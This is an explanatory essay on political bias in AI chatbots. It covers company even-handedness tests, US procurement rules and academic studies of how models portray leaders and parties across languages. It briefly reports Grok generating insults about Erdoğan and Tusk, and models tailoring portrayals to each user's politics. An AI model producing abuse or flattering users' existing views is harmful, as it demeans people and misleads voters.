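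OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The estimate covers all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't show how common bias is among political answers.

### Anthropic's test

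Anthropic compares answers to pairs of requests written from opposing political positions, such as a request for a persuasive essay supporting a policy and another for one opposing it. It wrote 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, including arguments, stories and jokes.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and decides whether one is better or whether they are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes to the test, a pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half:

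even-handedness = 100 × (pairs with P(similarly helpful) > 0.5) / (all pairs)

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly level. The comparison wasn't quite fair to GPT-5, which ran without a system prompt while the Claude models ran with one that asked for even-handedness, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can change the results appreciably. However, Gemini also ran without a system prompt and scored highest.

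The formula doesn't account for which side got the worse answer. A model that scores 95% might be erratic, giving Democrats and Republicans the worse answer equally often in the remaining 5% of pairs, or it might have a partisan tilt, giving the worse answer only to Republicans.

Claude was also grading its own responses, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the judge. The two judges agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But most pairs are even-handed, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Together, these figures imply that the judges would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance alone.

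The judges' ratings differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such a pair might contain a vivid speech attacking one politician and a polite paragraph about the difficulty of attacking her opponent, which a user would surely consider unequal.

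Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) uses the same measure and reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So many models now score near the top of the scale that the test no longer separates them very well. Anthropic was also working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

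In an independent test, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. It found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error. These results are compatible with Anthropic's scores, because an answer could fail Forum AI's test for using a poor source even if the model treated both parties identically.

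### Policies more than people

Both companies' tests are mainly about policy issues, and neither company reports how many of its prompts concern leaders or parties. OpenAI published ten sample questions. None names a politician or a party, and two mention "conservatives". Government and institutions, the largest subject area in its test, made up about a fifth of the material. Anthropic's topics pair opposing positions on issues such as abortion and police reform. Its published example sets Democratic against Republican healthcare policy, so parties do appear in some prompts.

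The tests incidentally cover some portrayals of voters. One of OpenAI's charged questions is why conservatives "weaponize" family values, and any answer will portray conservatives somehow. If the model accepts the premise, the judge should mark it down for amplifying the user's stance. But none of the scoring criteria measures whether a model gives one side's leaders worse traits than the other's. A model could score 97% on Anthropic's test and still call Marrow "shrill" in every profile, because the test's prompts are requests for help with political positions, not for profiles.

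Testers could easily adapt the method by asking for a 200-word profile of each party's leader and having the judge compare the traits, the sourcing of criticism and the space given to scandals. But leaders' records differ, a difficulty that matters less for essays on gun control.

### The US government's rules

In the United States, equal treatment is also a condition of selling AI to the federal government. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

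The order is a rule about neutrality, but it is rather one-sided. It names no dogma associated with the right. Its examples of bias, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, all concern race or gender. None concerns the portrayal of a present-day politician or party.

The neutrality principle is also narrower than it sounds. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and a vendor can comply by disclosing its system prompt or other documents. If a model learned from its training text to link one party with corruption, its developer would not be breaking the rule, since nobody put the link there on purpose.

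In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo told agencies to write the unbiased AI principles into new contracts and to request basic documents from vendors and a way for users to report biased outputs. Agencies may also ask for the results of vendors' bias tests. The memo's example is testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which is Anthropic's approach. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

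Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that vendors would be assessing themselves. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) pointed out that agencies only have to amend existing contracts where practicable, although most of the big developers already had contracts. She also accused the administration of ignoring its own standard by expanding its use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after campaigners had sent the administration examples of Grok repeating conspiracy theories.

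The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs for much of the government, revised the strictness of its requirement several times. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that models followed the principles, whereas its June draft required them to ensure it, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Contractors protested, and a trade coalition wrote that they could not in general "guarantee model neutrality", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

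The final version, which took effect on 19 October, is much weaker. It drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government can still suspend a model at any time and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

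The Pentagon followed the original order more closely. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that it sent its buyers a memo on 20 October with template contract wording for enforcing both principles and reminded them that compliance was mandatory. So in late 2026 the order and the budget office's guidance both remain in force, but the wording a vendor has to sign depends on the buyer. These rules don't cover the chatbots voters use at home, although a company may find it simpler to train one model for everybody.

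### Officials' complaints

Governments have also objected to particular portrayals. In February 2024, a user in India asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", the South China Morning Post reported. According to Scroll.in, Gemini cited his party's Hindu nationalism and its crackdown on dissent, among other reasons. Udayavani's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024) reports that Gemini gave no clear answer when asked the same question about Donald Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

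Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the answer about Modi broke India's IT rules and several provisions of its criminal code. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events. Chandrasekhar answered, "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from law," according to The Tribune.

Gemini's answer reported other people's opinions. Experts had made the accusation, so the sentence quoted wasn't an error, and it wasn't a stereotype, because it didn't generalise about a group. The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. Robert Paxton, a leading historian of fascism, had publicly called Trump a fascist in January 2021, so Gemini could have reported a similar accusation against him. But equal treatment doesn't settle whether Gemini should have reported the accusations against both men or declined to discuss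 either. The month after Gemini's answer, Google restricted its responses to election questions in India, which treats both sides alike but gives users less information.

In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after six chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism and three put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records on how they shape their chatbots' answers. He included Microsoft even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

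The ranking is better described as an opinion, although Bailey treated it as a factual error and cited Trump's support for Israel. Any ranking puts someone last, and the order depends on how much weight to give an embassy move, a speech or a dinner guest. A chatbot could have made factual errors in defending its ranking, but there is no correct order. Listing what each president did would have been more useful.

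The same week, Grok generated crude insults about several politicians on the social network X, after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. In Turkey, Grok's posts insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother. A court in Ankara ordered some of the posts blocked, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Turkish law punishes insulting the president with up to four years in prison. In Poland, Grok's posts called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor and insulted him in coarser terms. The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission.

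These outputs demeaned both men in the everyday sense, but probably not in Corvi and colleagues' narrower sense, because the insults attacked them as individuals. In ordinary political use, "traitor" also expresses an opinion, though a very hostile one. A rule of equal treatment does little to exclude these outputs, because Grok was foul about both a conservative and a liberal, so the view also needs a minimum standard of decency.

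In each of these cases, the official who complained belonged to the leader's own government or party, and Senator Blackburn complained about Gemma partly on her own behalf. This is not improper, but opposition leaders have no ministry to complain for them. If companies respond mainly to complaints that come with legal threats, their models will be more careful about people in power than about their opponents.

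### When records differ

The main objection to equal treatment is that it can produce false balance. Suppose that over ten years courts have convicted thirteen members of parliament of corruption, twelve from the governing party and one from Harbour. The sentence "Both parties have had problems with corruption" treats the two alike, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

Journalists have made the mistake of giving two sides equal weight when the evidence favored one. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined how leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to human causes and natural variation, long after most climate scientists had concluded that human activity was contributing to the warming.

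False balance tends to favour rulers, because they have had more chances to misuse power. An opposition leader can't jail journalists or award government contracts to relatives. A chatbot that criticises both sides equally must either exaggerate the opposition's faults or play down the government's, and the threat of prosecution makes the second more likely.

Supporters of equal treatment reply that they want the same standard for every side, and that one standard can lead to different verdicts. For example, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users. Twitter later suspended those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in 2020 about 4.4 times as often as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had shared far more links to low-quality news sites,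 even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. A neutral rule against such links would therefore have led to unequal suspensions.

In their written principles, OpenAI asks for several perspectives only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic asks for them where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Both companies' tests penalise refusals, so a model can't do well on them by avoiding politics altogether.

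Anthropic's scoring fits these principles less well because it rewards similar "strength of evidence" in the two answers. When a user asks what research supports each of two positions, and one has much better research behind it, an honest model will give a stronger answer for that position and may score lower as a result. The scoring also includes accuracy in some tasks, which may reduce this problem, but a developer that trained a model to maximize its score would still have a reason to make weak cases look stronger. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) says true neutrality is impossible, sets out eight ways to approximate it, and calls for more research into which are feasible and which users value.

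For leaders, the best answer to the objection is a name-swap test. If the model calls Marrow corrupt for taking a bribe, it should say the same of the prime minister for taking the same bribe. The test assumes identical records, but a chatbot describing real politicians has to deal with records that differ. The governing party had twelve convictions among 300 members of parliament, a rate of 4%, and Harbour had one among 20, a rate of 5%. The governing party looks worse by number and Harbour looks slightly worse by rate, so a developer who wants one standard for both parties still has to choose which measure to use.

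## The view that no portrayal of politics is neutral

A profile of a politician involves dozens of small decisions like the one between a count and a rate. A chatbot asked about Marrow has to choose which of her votes to include, whether to open with her rail policy or her party's treasurer, and whether to call her "outspoken" or "blunt". Some researchers conclude that every description of a political figure carries an assessment, so developers cannot find a neutral one. On this *pluralist view*, a society is better off with many models that differ openly than with one that its maker presents as neutral.

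*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) argues that no portrayal of politics is neutral, drawing on the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe holds that conflict between values is a permanent part of politics and that any apparent consensus leaves somebody out. She argues that democracy should therefore let people fight as adversaries, who accept each other's right to argue, instead of as enemies, an approach she calls *agonistic pluralism*. By her reasoning, a "neutral" profile of Marrow is one that the dominant groups in a society find unremarkable, and calling it neutral protects it from challenge.

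Buyl and colleagues are therefore wary of laws that require neutrality, which they think governments could abuse to restrict information. They would rather have regulators make companies disclose the design choices that affect a model's politics, and stop a few companies from dominating the market. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in an interview with PsyPost that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", and compares models to newspapers (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). Liberal democracies protect press freedom instead of requiring each newspaper to be neutral, and he suggests a similar "freedom of AI".

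If no portrayal of politics is neutral, an unflattering answer about Harbour can't be harmful merely because it departs from a neutral one. The greater danger is that one model's portrayal of Harbour becomes the only one most people see.

### How the study measured portrayals

Buyl and colleagues tested 19 models on 3,991 people from Pantheon, a database of famous people based on Wikipedia. Most were politicians, activists or soldiers, but the sample also included very famous people from other fields, such as the footballer Romelu Lukaku. The researchers asked questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They tested each model only in the languages it supported, which gave 77 combinations of model and language and about 307,000 responses. They discarded 16% of these, mostly because the model had declined to answer or had described the wrong person. For example, one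 Chinese model confused Dmitry Pavlov with the physiologist Ivan Pavlov.

The test had two stages. The researchers first asked a model to describe a person, for example with the prompt "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, told it that "someone" had written the text, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model chose one of five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. In pilot tests, models often refused when asked directly for a moral evaluation. The two-stage method also begins with a question that people really ask, unlike most political questionnaires.

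Claude rated its own description of Snowden "neutral". The full answer, which Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) print in a preprint of the study, shows why pluralists distrust that label. It mentions the American espionage charges and notes that some people call Snowden a hero and others a traitor. Under "impact", it lists a global debate about privacy, changes to surveillance laws and new policies at technology companies. It doesn't mention the damage to intelligence work that American officials alleged. Although each statement is defensible, an intelligence officer would be unlikely to consider the selection neutral.

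When the same model writes and scores a description, a low score could come from a harsh description or from a harsh reading of a mild one. Buyl and colleagues decided against using a single judge for every model because that judge's political bias would have affected all the scores. They also found that average scores were highest in Arabic and Chinese and lowest in Russian. A score of 0.75 may not mean the same thing in each language, so they looked mainly at which people a model portrayed better or worse than others.

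### Differences by language and country

Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4 tag each person's English Wikipedia summary with political themes, such as support for civil liberties or opposition to the European Union. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which data vary most. The main dimension ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation in average scores across themes. Answers in English, French and Spanish tended to favour people at the progressive end more than answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian did. Nobody systematically checked GPT-4's tags, and tagging from English summaries may have introduced a Western view of who counts as corrupt or peaceful.

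A model's country of origin made a similar difference. Western models portrayed people associated with human rights and inclusion relatively favourably, while Chinese models favoured people associated with state stability and economic control and were more critical of Chinese dissidents. The models furthest towards conservative nationalism were Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia. The effects of origin and language are hard to separate, because a company building a model for Russian speakers will probably train it on more Russian text.

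Buyl and colleagues found the starkest contrast when they compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The people the American models portrayed much more favourably were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models favoured were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

The first version of the study, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), covered 17 models, from China and elsewhere, and 4,339 people. It lists some of the people whose portrayals changed most with language alone. Jimmy Lai, who founded a pro-democracy newspaper in Hong Kong, and Nathan Law, an exiled former legislator, received higher scores in English. Deng Xiaoping and Li Peng, China's premier during the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, received higher scores in Chinese. But scores were also higher in English for Seishirō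 Itagaki and Tomoyuki Yamashita, Japanese generals whom the Allies hanged for war crimes, and for Ayman al-Zawahiri, who led al-Qaeda after Osama bin Laden. So propaganda in the Chinese portrayals doesn't explain all the differences between the two languages.

Models from the same country differed too. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, while xAI's Grok leaned towards people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen appeared more internationally oriented than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, which is aimed at the domestic market.

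De Bie says the models' viewpoints align "fairly strikingly" with the perceived views of their creators. That fits Gemini and Grok, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok more than Gemini, which few people would have guessed from the companies' reputations. The researchers did not investigate what caused the differences, so the title of their paper is a little stronger than its evidence. They collected the answers in late 2024, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

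### Leaders of democracies and autocracies

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight models for their opinions of the current leaders of 197 states. They adapted 39 questions from opinion surveys, such as whether the model approved of a leader's handling of the economy and whether the leader "can get things done". The models answered in English and Mandarin on a four-point scale. The researchers converted each answer, x, into a favourability score, s:

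s = (x − 2.5) / 1.5

The formula turns the lowest answer, 1, into −1 and the highest, 4, into +1. "Approve" is a 3, so it scores (3 − 2.5) / 1.5 = 0.33, while "disapprove" is a 2 and scores −0.33. A leader's overall score is the average across the questions. If a model gave Marrow 26 answers of 3 and 13 answers of 2, her score would be 0.11, which is slightly favourable.

The researchers then sorted the leaders by type of regime, using a classification from the V-Dem Institute, which studies democracy around the world. The average scores were:

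| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English | Democratic leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Democratic leaders, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
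| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Every model rated democratic leaders more favourably than authoritarian ones in both languages. The average gap was 0.17 in English, about a quarter of a step on the four-point scale, and 0.11 in Mandarin, though it didn't narrow for Gemini or Grok. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English, but six did the same for democratic leaders. Part of the change therefore reflects a general tendency towards higher ratings in Mandarin, which Buyl and colleagues also found in Chinese. Claude and Grok refused many of the questions, which makes their scores less reliable.

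In a second test, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the models a question that didn't mention politics, "Who is a Libyan role model?", and repeated it for 222 nationalities. On average, 38% of the people named in English and 45% of those named in Mandarin were political figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, classified 36% of the political figures in English and 42% of those in Mandarin as authoritarian. That is about one in seven of all the role models named in English and nearly one in five in Mandarin. Claude named Fidel Castro for Cuba, and Gemini named Bashar al-Assad for Syria.

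The models may have taken "role model" to mean an important historical figure. When the researchers added a definition that stressed good conduct towards others, the share of authoritarian figures fell, but not to zero. Some countries have had few democratic leaders to choose from, although a model could name a novelist or a doctor instead. A Syrian refugee who reads that Assad is a Syrian role model has good reason to feel misrepresented, even if the model used the term loosely.

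### Whether different portrayals are equally fair

These studies show that portrayals differ, but not that all of them are equally fair or accurate. If three newspapers reported that courts had convicted one, five and nine Harbour politicians, readers would conclude that at least two of the papers were wrong, not that there was no correct number. Buyl and colleagues say their results support the idea that culture and ideology define what counts as neutral. But they compared models only with each other, so the study couldn't have identified a fairer portrayal even if one existed.

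There is also evidence that some of the differences come from state control of the media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 1.6% of its documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions.

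Waight and colleagues further trained a small open model, Llama 2 13B, on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. The researchers also tested commercial models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, the models tended to portray the country's institutions and leaders more favourably in its own language than in English.

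No one outside the companies knows exactly what text the commercial models learned from, so the link to state media is an inference, though a well-supported one. That link gives readers a reason to trust some portrayals less than others. Writers who can criticise Deng Xiaoping without losing their jobs can correct each other's mistakes, and a model that learns from their writing benefits from those corrections. The English answers about Japanese generals show that a free press doesn't guarantee accuracy.

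Censorship is an even clearer problem for the pluralist view. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China's rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A model that omits a dissident's side of a story because the law demands it suppresses a viewpoint, even if it adds to the variety of models on the market. Mouffe's theory doesn't require anyone to welcome this. She limits democratic contest to opponents who accept each other's legitimacy and share a commitment to liberty and equality, though they may disagree about what those words mean.

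The pluralist argument is much stronger for selection and emphasis than for facts. Marrow either has a fraud conviction or she doesn't, but there is no rule for choosing which three of her hundred speeches belong in a short profile. Some choices are still worse than others. A profile that quotes only the speech in which she lost her temper is less fair than one that covers her main policies, although neither is completely neutral.

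*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought that neutrality of effect was impossible. If a chatbot accurately reports the conviction of Harbour's treasurer, Harbour will probably lose votes, so the report isn't neutral in effect. But the developer can be neutral in aim if it doesn't intend to help or hurt any party. De Bie's claim that neutrality can't be defined seems too strong, since people can define several kinds and achieve some of them better than others.

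### Whether one user would see several portrayals

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call the pluralist remedy "neutrality through diversity". They define it with a formula, in which M₁(x) to Mₙ(x) are the answers of n models to the same question, x:

Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k

The models are diverse enough if the variation in their answers exceeds a threshold, k. This remedy has two weaknesses. A model that invents a conviction for Marrow increases the variation, so a market can become more diverse by becoming less accurate. The formula also doesn't measure how many of the answers any one person reads. A country could have ten very different chatbots while each person uses only one and sees a single picture of Harbour.

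The comparison with newspapers is weakest on this point. Readers often know a paper's politics, and rival papers can attack its stories because everyone can see them. A chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, so Harbour's press office will never learn that it needs correcting. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that diversity works only if people know how the models lean, which developers seldom disclose. They also cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views, so many might choose a chatbot that agrees with them even if its leaning were clearly labelled.

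Differences between languages are even less likely to help. Few Americans will repeat a question about Jimmy Lai in Chinese to see whether the answer changes, and many couldn't read the result. Buyl and colleagues didn't study users, so their findings don't show that anyone encounters the variety between models.

A single model may also adapt to the person using it. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, warns of personalised echo chambers. If a model praises Marrow to her supporters and criticises her to her opponents, each user sees only the portrayal they already believed. One of the researchers, quoted by Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research funder's news service, recommends explicitly asking for the arguments on both sides. This is sensible, but the people who most need a second portrayal may be the least likely to ask for one.

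### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues also consider perfect neutrality impossible, since even a moderate position is political and saying nothing can favour whichever side is already stronger. But they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and conclude that developers should still try to get closer to it. Diversity across models is one of their eight techniques. Four others concern a single answer. If a user asks whether Marrow would make a good prime minister, a model could:

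- refuse to answer
- avoid the question by giving a related fact, such as when she became party leader
- set out all the reasonable views of her
- give one view and label its slant

Refusing to answer leaves the user without an answer, and a model that refuses questions about one party more often than questions about another is biased overall. Giving a related fact instead can imply an answer, especially if the fact is a politician's age. Setting out several views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Labelling a model as biased may not help much, since Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people who know about the bias.

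The remaining three apply to a model's behaviour as a whole. Developers could make it give consistent answers whoever is asking, make it mirror each user's politics, or publish its known slants. The first two conflict. Mirroring lets people choose what they hear, but it is hard to see why it should count as neutrality, and Fisher and colleagues themselves mark it down for fairness.

They also tested how four models handled political questions. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while Llama 3.3 took a side without labelling it in 8.1% of its answers and DeepSeek's R1 in 20.8%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample reached only 75% agreement.

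Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to 69% of questions about universal human rights with a range of viewpoints. Fisher and colleagues counted this against the model because they thought these questions deserved a direct answer. So even researchers who believe that neutrality is impossible treat some political questions as settled. Most supporters of democracy would agree with them about human rights, but a developer who adopts their approach still has to decide which other questions to treat as settled.

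Their most practical suggestion is a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings in several areas, such as economic and social policy, with separate labels for different countries and languages. The label would make the newspaper comparison more realistic, because users would know something about a chatbot's politics before relying on it. For portrayals of parties and voters, it could include a measure that is easier to check than slant, such as how far a model's description of Harbour voters differs from what those voters tell pollsters.

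## Do models exaggerate what parties and their voters stand for?

A label comparing a model's description of Harbour voters with those voters' poll answers might sometimes expose an invention, such as a policy that no Harbour voter supports, but it would probably expose an exaggeration more often. For example, Harbour voters may be a little less keen on military spending than other people, and a model may say "Harbour voters despise soldiers". Researchers have looked for this kind of exaggeration by asking models where a party stands and by having models play the party's voters.

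### How a small difference becomes a stereotype

Psychologists use the phrase *kernel of truth* for the idea that a stereotype exaggerates a real difference between groups. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. They argue that people judge a group by the traits that set it apart from some other group, and give too little weight to the traits most of its members have. A trait is *representative* of a group when this ratio is high:

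representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | other group)

Here P(trait | group) is the share of the group that has the trait. Suppose 10% of Harbour voters want to abolish the army, compared with 1% of other voters. The ratio is 10, so this wish is highly representative of Harbour voters, although 90% of them don't share it. If 70% of Harbour voters and 60% of other voters want cheaper rail fares, the ratio is only about 1.2. Abolishing the army therefore comes to mind first, even though a Harbour voter is seven times as likely to want cheaper rail fares.

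Bordalo and colleagues use the example of Florida, which Americans think of as full of old people. Only about 17% of its residents are over 65, and its age profile is close to the country's, but it differs most in its share of over-65s. Bordalo and colleagues explain the stereotype that Republicans are rich in the same way. In the data they used, rich people were more common among Republicans than among Democrats, so people overestimate how many Republicans are rich.

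They also tested the idea on groups that nobody has prejudices about. In one experiment, 301 people looked for 15 seconds at cartoons of 25 girls and 25 boys. Some participants saw 13 purple and 12 green T-shirts in each group. For others, the boys' green shirts were blue, so green was distinctive of the girls and blue of the boys. The share of participants who wrongly remembered the less common colour as the most common one rose from 35% to 46%, though the girls' shirts hadn't changed. The effect was not very robust. Three of the 11 samples in the full set of experiments showed the opposite effect, but the result was significant when the researchers pooled similar experiments.

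The stereotype of a group therefore depends on which other group it is compared with. Harbour voters may come across as pacifists when compared with a nationalist party and as militarists when compared with the Greens.

### Measuring exaggeration

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied this account to language models. They took ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey that asks voters to place themselves and each party on scales. On health insurance, for example, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. Nine of the questions used a seven-point scale, and the one on abortion used a four-point scale. Jeoung and colleagues asked six models to place each party on these scales, running each model 20 times.

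To measure exaggeration they used an equation from Bordalo and colleagues, in which a distorted belief pushes a group away from the group it is compared with:

predicted mean = (1 + γ) × actual mean − γ × other party's actual mean

Subtracting the actual mean from both sides leaves γ multiplied by the difference between the parties, so

γ = (predicted mean − actual mean) / (actual mean − other party's actual mean)

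If Republican voters average 5, Democratic voters average 3 and a model places Republicans at 6, then γ = (6 − 5) / (5 − 3) = 0.5. The model has placed Republicans too far from Democrats by half the real distance between the two averages. A γ of zero means no exaggeration, and a negative γ means the model has placed Republicans too far in the Democratic direction.

On health insurance, Republican voters averaged 4.9 and Democratic voters 3.1. Survey respondents placed the Republican Party at 5.1, close to its voters' average. GPT-3.5 placed it at 6.9, which gives a γ of 1.11.

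Jeoung and colleagues ran a second test with a questionnaire on moral values, such as loyalty and fairness, using answers from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats. The averages for the Republican side were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | γ, political issues | γ, moral values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 (0.86) | 0.27 (0.50) |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 (1.03) | 0.45 (0.67) |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 (0.71) | 0.60 (1.13) |
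| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 (1.74) | 0.02 (0.54) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 (1.75) | 0.90 (0.51) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 (2.19) | −0.33 (2.18) |
| People | 0.44 (1.16) | no data |

Every model exaggerated more than people did on political issues, but the spreads are very wide, partly because γ divides by the real difference between the parties. On women's rights, Republican and Democratic voters were only 0.27 points apart, so people's γ was above 3 even though their guess was off by less than a point.

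That question and abortion account for all of the exaggeration in the human average, which is about zero on the other eight issues. On those eight, Llama 2 averages about 0.1, GPT-4 about 0.8 and GPT-3.5 about 1.6. So the evidence of exaggeration is good for the GPT models and weak for Llama 2.

The errors also fit the pattern that the kernel-of-truth account predicts. On defence spending, Republicans most often placed themselves at 4, but the position that most distinguished them from Democrats was 6. GPT-3.5 overshot the Republican average by 2.0 points and GPT-4 by 1.4. On the general scale from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most common Republican position and the most distinctive one, and both models overshot the average by only 0.9 points.

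These values of γ are only for Republicans, and GPT-4 may have misplaced Democrats by more. In a separate check, GPT-4 put the Democratic Party about 1.4 points to the left of Democratic voters and the Republican Party about half a point to the right of Republican voters.

### The party may stand further out than its voters

In this method, the predictions are about the party, but the actual means come from voters describing themselves. If Harbour's voters average 3 on defence but its programme and its members of parliament are at 2, a model that answers 2 is correct about the party, yet γ would still count the answer as an exaggeration. Politicians and activists often hold firmer views than their party's voters, so this is a realistic possibility.

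Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use placements of the party as a stand-in for beliefs about its supporters. They argue that if the stand-in is about equally good for every issue, differences in exaggeration between issues are still informative. That defends their theory fairly well, but it does little to support a claim about how much models exaggerate overall.

Part of the result still holds when the models are compared with human guesses. Survey respondents answered the same question about the party on the same scale, so any gap between a party and its voters should have affected their answers too. It is therefore fair to conclude that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro placed the Republican Party further to the right than ordinary Americans did. The Americans may have been wrong, though, since people misjudge parties too.

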